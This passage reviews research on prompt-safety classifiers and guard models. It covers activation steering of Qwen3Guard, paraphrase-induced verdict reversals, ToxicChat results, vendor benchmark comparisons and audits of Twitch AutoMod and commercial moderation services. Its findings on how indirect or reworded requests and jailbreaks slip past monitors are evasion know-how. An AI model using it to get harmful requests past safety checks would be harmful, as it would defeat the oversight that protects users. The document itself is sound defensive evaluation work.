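The exact rates depend on the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold. When Karne instead set it to flag 1% of prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations, every guard needed a higher score to flag a prompt. Qwen3Guard then missed 330 of the 344 requests that Gemma had refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded less explicitly, up from 245. Karne also repeated the study with a different protected model, Qwen3-32B. This tests the overlap between the two layers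 but adds no evidence about how the guards respond to wording, because a guard's score for a prompt doesn't depend on the model behind it. The flag rates come from a single study with one set of reworded requests, so other researchers would need to test new requests, preferably written by people, before the percentages could be treated as typical.

### Shifting a guard's activations

Karne also changed how explicit a request appeared inside Qwen3Guard without changing its text. Using half of the requests, Karne subtracted the guard's activations for each indirect version from those for the blunt version and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the guard's activations that corresponds to greater explicitness. Karne then added a multiple of it to the activations for indirect requests in the other half:

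$$h' = h + \alpha\,s\,e$$

Here *h* is the original activation at one layer, *e* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *s* is the average size of the difference between the indirect and blunt versions. With *α* = 1, the activations move as far as they would, on average, if the blunt version replaced the indirect one. Karne applied the shift at eight layers at once.

The experiment used only indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Qwen3Guard normally flagged 26% of them. The table shows how this rate changed, along with three comparisons.

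| Size of shift (*α*) | Explicitness | Explicitness, with the harm direction removed | Explicitness, learned from harmless prompts | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect, so the guard wasn't flagging requests merely because Karne had disturbed its activations. Random shifts began to damage the guard at twice the full size, and Karne reports no results beyond *α* = 1.

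A shift towards explicitness might raise the flag rate by making the request look more harmful to the guard. To test this, Karne estimated a harm direction from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, then removed the part of the shift that lay along it. Half a step of the remaining shift still raised the flag rate from 26% to 57%, although the guard's position along the harm direction hardly changed. Karne points out that other directions may also carry information about harm, so removing one doesn't remove all of it.

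The most informative comparison used 450 harmless prompts, also written at three levels of explicitness. Because these prompts are harmless, a direction learned from them can't represent the difference between a hidden harmful aim and an open one. A full step along this direction still raised the flag rate to 96%.

The text stayed the same throughout, so its ambiguity and machine-written style can't explain why the flag rate rose. Both could still affect the direction, which averages all the differences between the indirect and blunt versions. If language models write indirect prompts in a recognisable style, the shift moves the activations away from that style as well as towards explicitness.

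All the requests in the experiment were harmful, so it shows only that the shift was enough to trigger a flag when the rest of the prompt already contained evidence of harm. The shift might not make the guard flag a harmless prompt, and applying it to such prompts would test that. Karne steered only one guard and describes the result as consistent with the flag rates, not as proof that explicitness caused them.

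### Separating wording, intent and instructions

Researchers can also keep texts unchanged and vary the question a model has to answer about them. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four general language models to judge texts by one criterion at a time. The surface criterion is whether sensitive expressions are severe, repeated or dominant. The intent criterion is whether the author expresses or encourages harmful behaviour. The actionable-detail criterion is whether the text itself gives instructions or details that someone could copy.

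The four datasets they used have labels that mix these criteria, so the researchers had to create separate ones. They had GPT-4.1, which was not one of the four models under test, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria. Fixed rules then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text counts as unsafe for intent if

$$f_{\text{theme}} > 3,\qquad f_{\text{support}} > 3,\qquad f_{\text{support}} - f_{\text{distance}} > 2$$

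where *f*~theme~ is how far the text concerns harm, *f*~support~ is how far the author wants or approves of what it describes, and *f*~distance~ is how far the author criticises it or reports it neutrally. A news report about a threat would score high on theme and distance but low on support, so the rule would label it safe. The researchers call the scoring scheme DECO, short for Diagnostic Evaluation of COntent.

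The table shows each model's recall on ToxicChat, the benchmark of real chatbot prompts. The second column uses the benchmark's own labels, and the other three use labels derived from DECO.

| Model | Benchmark's own labels | Surface expression | Harmful intent | Actionable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
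| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Of the three criteria, surface expression had the highest recall for all four models. Recall for intent was much lower for Gemini, moderately lower for GPT-5.2 and Llama, and slightly lower for Qwen, the smallest of the four. The gap also depended on the dataset. On news-site comments from Civil Comments, recall for intent ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, while recall for surface expression was at least 0.83. On the sample that OpenAI published with its early moderation model, recall for intent was between 0.80 and 0.90, about as high as for surface expression.

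The models had high recall on surface expression but also raised many false alarms. The criterion excludes mild or incidental swearing, but the models often flagged it anyway, as in a complaint about a disappointing film.

Under the criterion for actionable detail, a request for instructions counts as safe because the user hasn't supplied any. The scores for this criterion therefore don't measure how well the models detect requests for dangerous help. Llama flagged a question about getting away with murder as actionable detail, although the question contained no method.

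Zhang and colleagues found that models often confused harmful intent with actionable detail. The four models labeled both correctly for only 6% to 17% of the ToxicChat texts that were unsafe on one and safe on the other. They seem to have responded to how harmful a text was overall, even when the instructions asked about one aspect of it. This is a problem for operators who give a general language model a written policy and expect it to apply each clause separately.

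The reliability of these figures depends on the DECO labels. On OpenAI's sample, they agreed with the original labels for 86% of texts on surface expression, 75% on intent and 70% on actionable detail. Some disagreement is expected, since OpenAI's annotators weren't applying these three criteria. In a better check, five people with a background in language processing labeled 200 texts by the new criteria. When there was a clear majority, it matched the DECO label for 82% of texts on surface expression, 84% on intent and 98% on actionable detail. Any two of the five agreed with each other less often, on average 70%, 71% and 83% of the time, so people also find surface expression and intent hard to judge.

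Gemini's recall of 0.16 for intent should still be read with caution. Its accuracy on the same labels was 55%. In the ToxicChat test set that Karne used, people had labelled about 7% of the prompts harmful. If DECO had labelled a similar share unsafe for intent, Gemini could have reached 55% accuracy only by wrongly flagging about 42% of the other prompts. But Zhang and colleagues describe Gemini as conservative on this dataset, meaning it flagged relatively little. More likely, a much larger share of the prompts counted as harmful in intent under the DECO rules than the benchmark's annotators had labelled harmful. If so, some of Gemini's misses may be defensible.

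### Verdicts that change under paraphrase

Paraphrasing a text can change a guard's verdict even when the paraphrase isn't meant to be more or less explicit. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had six guards score chatbot answers and then paraphrases of those answers. In one pair of refusals, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The only alarming word in either refusal is "unsafe".

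The researchers sorted the original answers by the guard's own score and counted how many had at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
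| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

When a guard confidently called an answer unsafe, it often called at least one paraphrase of that answer safe. The opposite change was rare. A small change in wording would therefore be more likely to remove a flag than to create one.

The percentages are higher than the chance that a single paraphrase changes the verdict. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing it, an answer with ten paraphrases would have about a 40% chance of at least one reversal. Values such as exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers fell in the unsafe group.

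Part of the asymmetry may come from sorting the answers by score. When a guard flags very few answers as unsafe, some of them were probably flagged because of an unusual phrase, and a paraphrase that drops it returns the score to normal. The reversal may then correct a false alarm, as it would for the refusal that contains the word "unsafe". Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since the same small language model wrote and checked them, though on a separate test of sentence similarity, over 90% of the pairs that the model judged highly similar were.

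The guards evaluated answers, so the rates don't directly apply to prompts. Pinneri and Louizos also didn't record whether each paraphrase was more or less explicit than the original. A reversal therefore shows that wording affected the verdict, but not which feature of the wording was responsible.

The guards were less stable when the researchers had the answers rewritten in four conspicuous styles: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. Among answers that the larger Llama Guard 3 had confidently called safe, the share with at least one reversal rose from 0.25% to 6.47%. For the larger Granite Guardian, it rose from 0.06% to 18.90%. Legal jargon and pirate talk have no obvious connection to harm, so explicitness is probably not the only feature of wording that affects these guards.

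## How much harmful use the classifiers catch in real chatbot prompts

Tests with reworded requests show how a classifier responds to wording, but an operator also needs to know how much harmful use it catches in real traffic. A classifier can miss a harmful prompt because its label set has no category for that harm, in which case even a classifier that reproduced its labels perfectly would pass the prompt. It can also miss a prompt whose harm has a category, because the prompt lacks the explicit words that the classifier has learned to associate with that harm. Developers have to add a category and label examples of it to fix the first problem, but they need different examples under an existing category to fix the second.

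### Harms without a category

Perspective API scores toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. The documentation of *perspective package* defines a threat as expressing an intention to hurt a person or group, so a calm question about making a weapon isn't one. Markov and colleagues used five top-level categories in 2022, and OpenAI now documents thirteen categories.

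*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, a company that makes guard models, gives a more detailed list. It describes two guards trained on examples generated from 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. Of the policies, 29 are for harmful prompts and 17 are for harmless ones. The table shows where four harms belong under each scheme.

| Harm | Perspective API | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, current | HaloGuard 1.0 |
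|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | None | None | Illicit | Implied: fraud-prevention training counts as a harmless topic close to a harmful one |
| Cyberattack | None | None | Illicit | Offensive cyber |
| Weapons | None, except in threats | None, except in threats, support for violence or very graphic violence | Illicit, or illicit/violent if the text refers to violence or procuring a weapon | Chemical weapons, among others |
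| Self-harm | None | Graphic descriptions or support | Three categories: general, intent and instructions | Self-harm |

OpenAI's current list of categories covers fraud and cyberattacks only under "illicit", which includes advice on any illegal act. A developer who wants to block fraud but not questions about shoplifting gets a single score for both. The definition describes content that gives advice, while prompts usually ask for it, but OpenAI's example, "how to shoplift", suggests that requests count too. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company added illicit content as a text-only category when it introduced its current line of models. Earlier evaluations of the endpoint therefore tested a classifier with no category for most requests for criminal help.

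Overall recall combines the two gaps. Let *c* be the share of harmful prompts whose harm has a category, and suppose the classifier never flags the others. Then

$$\text{recall} = c \times r_{\text{named}}$$

where *r*~named~ is the recall on harms with a category. If *c* is 60% and the classifier catches half of those prompts, overall recall is 30%. Better training on the existing categories could raise it to 60% at most. Adding the missing categories, with the same recall on each, would raise it to 50%.

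A classifier catches some harms it has no category for, because people sometimes write about them rudely. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tested Perspective on 491 web pages that experts at Microsoft had labelled for five types of harm. Perspective caught 51% of the harmful pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were harmful. Of the 167 harmful labels, 84 were for hate, violence or sexual content, which Perspective's attributes roughly cover. The other 83 were for illegal acts, self-harm or ideological harm such as health disinformation, which its attributes don't cover.

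Mendu and colleagues published no breakdown of Perspective's results by harm, so we can't conclude that it caught the first half and missed the second. One of their examples of ideological harm has an obscenity in its web address, and Perspective could catch a page like that by its language.

In a test on the sample that OpenAI published with its early moderation model, Perspective caught only 55% of the undesired texts and Llama Guard 3 caught 81%. The sample covers sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, so the categories Perspective lacks matter less there. Perspective's higher precision, 0.82 against Llama Guard's 0.56, offset its lower catch rate, and both had an F1 of 0.66. The sample has 522 undesired texts and 1,158 others, so these figures imply about 60 false alarms for Perspective and 330 for Llama Guard.

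### Real prompts in 2023

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first toxicity benchmark made from real conversations with a chatbot. It contains 10,166 prompts that people sent to the public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023, and uses only the opening prompt of each conversation. Four researchers labelled the prompts and judged 7.1% of them toxic. On a trial set of 720 prompts they agreed 96% of the time, but labellers would often agree by chance when about 93% of the prompts are harmless.

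The researchers ran existing classifiers on half of the prompts, using each provider's recommended threshold. ToxDectRoberta is a toxicity classifier trained on tweets, and HateBERT is a version of BERT trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned. The table converts the published recall and precision into counts for every 1,000 toxic prompts, which would arrive alongside about 13,100 harmless ones.

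| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught, of 1,000 | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 27 | about 3 | 90.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 117 | about 22 | 84.3% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 224 | about 71 | 75.9% |
| HateBERT | 773 | about 11,500 | 6.3% |

Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint were usually right when they flagged a prompt, but they flagged very few. The reported percentages are consistent with a test half containing 366 toxic prompts, in which Perspective flagged 11 prompts, 10 of them correctly, and OpenAI's endpoint flagged 51, 43 of them correctly. Perspective's precision is uncertain because it is based on only 11 flags, but its recall is clearly low.

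Recall was not low for every classifier. HateBERT caught 77.3% of the toxic prompts, but its precision was only 6.3%, so it was hardly a better classifier. If Lin and colleagues scored the whole test half, it also flagged almost nine in ten of the harmless prompts, and flagging prompts at random would have given slightly higher precision. They write that they scored only the prompts people had read, but HateBERT's figures don't fit that. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) counts 2,853 such prompts in the test half of a later version of the dataset, 362 of them harmful. To catch 77.3% of those 362 at a precision of 6.3%, HateBERT would have had to flag more than 4,400 prompts, which is more than the 2,853 there were.

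Jailbreaks, attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules, don't explain most of the misses. They made up about a quarter of the toxic prompts, and toxicity classifiers aren't built to detect them. Perspective caught only 1.2% of them and OpenAI's endpoint 10.5%. But leaving them out raises recall only to about 3% for Perspective and 12% for OpenAI's endpoint.

The threshold is a more likely reason that Perspective missed toxic prompts. Its recommended threshold was 0.7, on a scale meant for comments. In their trial, Lin and colleagues found that no threshold cleanly separated toxic prompts from the rest, but prompts with higher scores were generally more likely to be toxic. At a threshold of about 0.04, Perspective would have caught 47 of the 48 toxic prompts they counted. It would also have flagged roughly a third of the harmless prompts, judging by how many it later let through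 at that setting. Perspective's scores thus contained useful information about prompts, but an operator who kept the recommended threshold got almost none of it.

Lin and colleagues used this information to save work. They ran Perspective on a first batch of 7,599 prompts and accepted the 4,668 that scored below that low threshold as non-toxic without reading them. They then read another 2,756 prompts to enlarge the test set. In the trial, the pre-screening missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%. Any toxic prompts missed this way were the ones with the lowest Perspective scores. The benchmark may therefore understate how often toxic prompts are politely worded, and it slightly overstates Perspective's accuracy because its misses among those prompts went uncounted.

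The labels also only approximate harmful use. Lin and colleagues took their definitions from a competition on detecting offensive language in social media, and counted sexism, hateful speech and other undesired content as toxic. A rude but harmless prompt could therefore count as toxic. Perspective caught only 2.7% of the prompts labeled toxic, even though the labels followed a standard fairly close to its own.

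### The same model trained on comments and on prompts

Lin and colleagues tested whether the training data was the problem by training the same small model, RoBERTa, on several datasets and testing each version on ToxicChat. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% |
| ConvAbuse, from conversations with three chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% |
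| ToxiGen, machine-written statements about minorities | 20.4% | 61.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, sentences from the web | 36.9% | 67.5% |
| Six earlier datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| ToxicChat's own training half | 75.9% | 68.7% |

The version trained on ToxicChat caught more than three times as many toxic prompts as the version trained on Jigsaw's comments, and with better precision. Both versions used the same model, so its size and design can't explain the difference. The amount of data probably doesn't explain it either, since the half of ToxicChat used for training was not particularly large and combining six other datasets didn't help. Of the earlier datasets, ConvAbuse gave the best balance of precision and recall. Its text also comes from conversations with machines, which suggests that the setting matters. Markov and colleagues had already found, similarly, that models trained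 on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic.

The comparison shows a mismatch between comments and prompts, but it doesn't establish that reliance on explicit words is the cause. Prompts differ from comments in subject and in form, since they give instructions and ask questions. Different people labeled ToxicChat, using a different definition of toxicity, and their labels included jailbreaks. The share of toxic examples in the training data also affects how readily a model predicts toxicity. Any of these factors could lower recall even if the classifiers didn't rely on explicit words.

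The model trained on ToxicChat's training half also had an advantage, because that half came from the same chatbot, the same two weeks and the same four annotators as the test half. If several users pasted in the same jailbreak, copies could have ended up in both halves. The model caught 83.5% of the jailbreaks, which is higher than its recall on toxic prompts overall and consistent with some of them being near-duplicates of training prompts. It may have learned shortcuts of its own that happen to work on prompts from Vicuna's users.

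The results for the versions trained on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen are also hard to explain by keywords alone. Both had high recall but poor precision, so they tended to flag too much rather than too little. The toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts come from Perspective, yet the version trained on them caught 67.5% of the toxic prompts, while Perspective itself caught 2.7% at its recommended threshold.

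One way to test the keyword explanation would be to compare recall on toxic prompts with and without explicit words, preferably among prompts on the same subjects. Lin and colleagues didn't report this comparison. They say a likely reason for the misses is that the toxicity is hidden behind "seemingly friendly questions or instructions", and the controlled tests make that plausible.

### Current guard models

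Almost all of these classifiers are old, and operators can now screen prompts with guard models made for the purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, compares the two HaloGuard models with eight from other developers. The table shows F1 for some of these models on four of the paper's seven benchmarks.

| Guard model | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.3 | 73.0 | 97.2 | 70.6 |
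| WildGuard, 7B | 70.8 | 88.9 | 98.9 | 80.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 72.9 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 71.6 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 75.6 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 71.5 | 88.1 | 98.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68.9 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B | 83.5 | 95.9 | 98.7 | 87.9 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 4B | 84.5 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 89.2 |

WildGuardTest mixes ordinary prompts with ones written to deceive a model. Aegis 2.0's test set has 1,964 prompts labelled by people, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Only ToxicChat is a sample of what people typed into a chatbot.

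F1 doesn't reveal recall directly, but it sets a minimum. Precision can't exceed 100%, so

$$\text{recall} \ge \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

with F1 written as a fraction. Llama Guard 4 must therefore have caught at least 34% of ToxicChat's harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard at least 53% and the larger HaloGuard at least 73%. The scoring may differ from that of Lin and colleagues, but these minimums are so far above 2.7% and 11.7% that guard models clearly catch much more than Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint did in 2023.

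Guard models can also score badly on ToxicChat because they flag prompts the annotators considered acceptable. The scores for Qwen3Guard match those of its strict mode, and in loose mode it reaches 82.8. Loose mode flags fewer prompts, so it can't catch more of the harmful ones, and the gain must come from fewer false alarms. False alarms therefore largely explain Qwen3Guard's weakness on ToxicChat in strict mode. When Qwen3Guard runs in loose mode, HaloGuard's lead shrinks from about 16 points to less than 2 for the larger model.

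Choices like this are a reason for caution about Astroware AI's comparison, since the company makes one of the classifiers being compared. It tuned HaloGuard's thresholds separately for each category on held-out data, while Qwen3Guard appears in a mode that suits some benchmarks and not others. The report also gives the larger HaloGuard's false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a guard for answers, repeats the earlier scores on prompts, so it doesn't provide a second measurement.

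*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), also by developers of a guard, reports a separate comparison on ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0. Its score for Llama Guard 4 matches the HaloGuard comparison on Aegis 2.0's prompts (0.71 in both) but is lower on ToxicChat (0.26 versus 0.513). A score of 0.26 implies only that recall is at least 15%.

Differences in scoring could produce such a gap. The Breeze Guard evaluation, for example, uses only the ToxicChat prompts that people had read and counts a prompt as harmful if it has either a toxicity or a jailbreak label. The same guard would score differently if the evaluation included the prompts Perspective had screened out or ignored the jailbreak labels. The guard's threshold and the hazard list in its instructions also affect the score. A ToxicChat score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states these choices.

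A classifier's training data can overlap with the test set too. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* marks some of its scores for this reason, reporting an overlap of at least 21.3% for Aegis 2.0's prompts and 3.2% for ToxicChat. It also flags an NVIDIA guard's score of 0.87 on Aegis 2.0 for possible leakage. High scores on Aegis 2.0 may therefore partly reflect training on its prompts.

Independent evidence covers only some of the guards in this table. Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* also tested Qwen3Guard on 24 sets of harmful prompts, including ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, at the same 1% false positive rate. Its average recall was 44%. This test is harder than ordinary traffic because many of the sets contain requests that researchers had deliberately reworded. The test also keeps false alarms at a level that an operator might accept, which the F1 comparisons don't.

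### Are the missed prompts really harmful?

Astroware AI argues that HaloGuard's published error rates overstate its failures because many benchmark labels are wrong. Its reviewers examined 1,420 of the guard's apparent failures and judged 731 (51.5%) to be errors in the benchmark. They blamed the label for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. The supposed misses include paraphrasing exercises, obvious exaggeration and requests to view public information. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller HaloGuard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

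Some of this is believable, since annotators who are told to look for harm may label doubtful prompts as harmful, and other researchers have found benign prompts in safety benchmarks. But the reviewers judged each case by the policies that HaloGuard was trained to follow. If HaloGuard missed a harm that those policies omit, the reviewers would treat the label as an error and count HaloGuard's answer as correct.

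The reviewers also examined only the prompts on which the guard and the benchmark disagreed. Correcting those labels can only improve the guard's score. If the guard and an annotator had both missed a harmful prompt, nobody would have reviewed it. For a fair estimate of the miss rate, people would also need to review the prompts on which the guard and the benchmark agreed, without knowing how the guard had classified them.

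### Benchmarks of plainly worded prompts

Six of the eight guards scored higher on HarmBench than on the other three benchmarks in the table. *ExpGuard* explains that all 239 HarmBench prompts are harmful, so false alarms are impossible, precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 100. Converted to recall, the scores mean that Llama Guard 4 caught 226 of the 239 prompts, WildGuard caught 234, and Qwen3Guard caught all of them.

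These are the plain versions of HarmBench's requests, without the text that attackers add around them. The same Qwen3Guard flagged only about half of the HarmBench requests in Karne's set when their wording was indirect, though at a different threshold. If some real users are less direct, recall on plainly worded requests is an upper estimate of recall on real traffic, and the benchmark does not measure the difference.

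Some misses on HarmBench have causes other than wording. The set includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which a guard without a copyright policy would let through. This may partly explain why ShieldGemma caught only 96 of the 239 prompts and NemoGuard caught 144. On ToxicChat, both scored higher than Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

Plainly worded benchmarks also raise the averages that developers advertise. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes SimpleSafetyTests, another of the seven benchmarks in the HaloGuard comparison, as a compact set of prompts with clear unsafe intent. Llama Guard 4 scores 98.0 on it. Removing SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench from the comparison would lower Llama Guard 4's average from 75.9 to 67.2, Qwen3Guard's from 86.2 to 80.8, and the larger HaloGuard's from 92.1 to 89.1. ShieldGemma's average would hardly change, because its low score on HarmBench offsets its higher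 one on SimpleSafetyTests.

A classifier could miss many of the requests in such benchmarks with little harm, because the language model refuses them anyway. Gemma 4, the model in Karne's study, answered only 60 of the 647 benchmark requests in their original wording, even with eight attempts at each. A classifier that caught only the other 587 would have a recall of 91% without preventing any answers.

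Guards catch answered requests less often than refused ones. The table compares only requests that state their aim directly, so differences between the three levels of explicitness don't explain the result. Each guard's threshold is again set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Guard model | Caught among 576 requests Gemma refused | Caught among 71 requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83% | 35% |
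| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78% | 39% |

All four guards have lower recall on the requests that Gemma answers than on the whole benchmark, though with only 71 answered requests, each figure in the last column could be off by about ten percentage points. The answered requests may be milder, or may involve harms that both Gemma and the guards miss. Wording may also vary among the requests that count as direct.

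In Karne's test, running two classifiers and blocking a prompt if either one flagged it caught only slightly more requests than the best single classifier did at the same false-alarm rate. Karne tried every pair of seven monitors, the four guards and three that read Gemma's internal activations, on the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them while flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. The best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold was loosened to allow that many false alarms, it missed 116 on its own. In most pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

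## Audits of moderation services in use

Anyone can download and run most of the guard models in these comparisons, but many classifiers in use are closed. A company runs them on its own servers, and outsiders see only the results. In an outside audit, researchers send a live service texts that people have already labelled and compare its decisions with the labels. They don't see the model or its training data, and often they don't know which version they are testing.

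An audit tests the whole service, including any word lists and thresholds that a test of the model alone would leave out. The error rates it measures are therefore close to what users experience, but the auditors often can't tell which part of the service caused an error.

### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a video site where viewers of a live stream comment in a chat. Its AutoMod tool holds suspicious messages for the channel's moderators to review. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod with more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. They sent about 300,000 messages across all their experiments between December 2024 and January 2025.

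The researchers set up channels that only they could see, so that other users would not be exposed to the hateful messages. One automated account posted the messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices of which messages it had held and why. Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts.

Some messages reached neither of the two listening accounts. Most of these contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch uses a word list to remove such messages before AutoMod processes them.

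The audit of Twitch used AutoMod's four filters for discrimination and slurs, usually at the strictest level. The table shows the share of messages that Twitch blocked.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts written to mislead hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
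| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real comments that express hate indirectly | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages overall and 94% of those in the Implicit Hate Corpus. On DynaHate it blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so its decisions were no better than chance. The overall figures depend on how many messages came from each dataset, and DynaHate accounts for much of the 16%. SBIC's harmless messages may include some offensive ones, because the researchers counted a message as hateful only if it had the highest offensiveness score.

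Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words in the messages that AutoMod misclassified. The model found none in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed, but it found some in nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod blocked. These results are consistent with a filter that relies on swear words. But the 73% figure means little without a comparison to the harmless messages that AutoMod allowed. Swearing could be common in those too, because the dataset was designed to mislead classifiers.

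A controlled test gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 110 hateful SBIC comments that AutoMod had missed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Nothing else in the comments had changed, so the change to a slur was enough to get these hateful comments blocked. AutoMod was right to block the new versions, which were more hateful, but it should also have blocked the originals, which were already offensive. The test doesn't show whether AutoMod's machine learning or a word list blocked the new versions.

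AutoMod also blocked harmless messages because of particular words. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited words when people clearly use them in an empowering way. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases from SBIC, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write inoffensive statements around them, including educational and supportive ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a middle setting called "Some Filtering" and 98.5% at the strictest setting. It also held the message "All LGBTQ people should live freely" and listed the reason as "Sexuality, sex, or gender".

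These rates are far higher than the 2% to 9% of harmless messages that AutoMod blocked in SBIC, ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus. They come from only 20 phrases, which the researchers picked for their sensitivity, so they don't estimate how often Twitch blocks harmless messages in general. They do show that AutoMod seldom distinguished supportive uses of these phrases from hostile ones.

AutoMod also didn't seem to consider the surrounding conversation. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether the researchers sent them alone or alternated them with harmless ones. This is a weak test of context, since unrelated comments don't form a conversation that could change a message's meaning.

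Seven general language models reproduced the labels more closely than AutoMod did. Given Twitch's guidelines but no examples, the models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24% in the same comparison. Their F1 scores imply a precision of roughly 66% to 80%, compared with about 58% for AutoMod. The models had between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and some may be too slow or expensive for a live chat.

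### Five commercial services

Twitch built AutoMod for its own chats, but other companies sell or give away moderation services that any website can use. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of them: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective API. They sent about five million queries based on four datasets. Roughly half the texts in the datasets were hateful.

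Much of the hate in the ToxiGen and SBIC datasets is implicit, conveyed by stereotypes or insinuation. Civil Comments, which has longer comments, and HateXplain, which has short posts, contain more explicit hate. Each cell of the table gives the share of hateful texts that the service missed, followed by the share of harmless texts that it flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
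|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Google | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% or 54% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |
| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |

One cell has two values because the published figures conflict. The paper reports that OpenAI's service missed 33.2% of ToxiGen's hateful texts and that it was 70.3% accurate. Half the texts were hateful and the service flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so 70.3% accuracy would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. The published F1 score also fits the higher figure. OpenAI's apparent lead over Amazon in catching ToxiGen's hateful texts may therefore result from a misprint.

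A diagram in the paper also gives each service a single "performance score", from 0.59 for Google to 0.83 for OpenAI, without naming the metric. The scores don't match the detailed results. Microsoft has the second-highest score, 0.81, but was among the weakest services on most of the datasets.

The services missed 22% to 75% of the hateful texts in the two datasets with more implicit hate, compared with 2% to 28% in the two with more explicit hate. Each service missed more in ToxiGen and SBIC than in HateXplain. Services that relied on explicit words would show this pattern, but the datasets also differ in source, length and labelling. Perspective did especially well on Civil Comments, perhaps because Jigsaw had those comments labelled.

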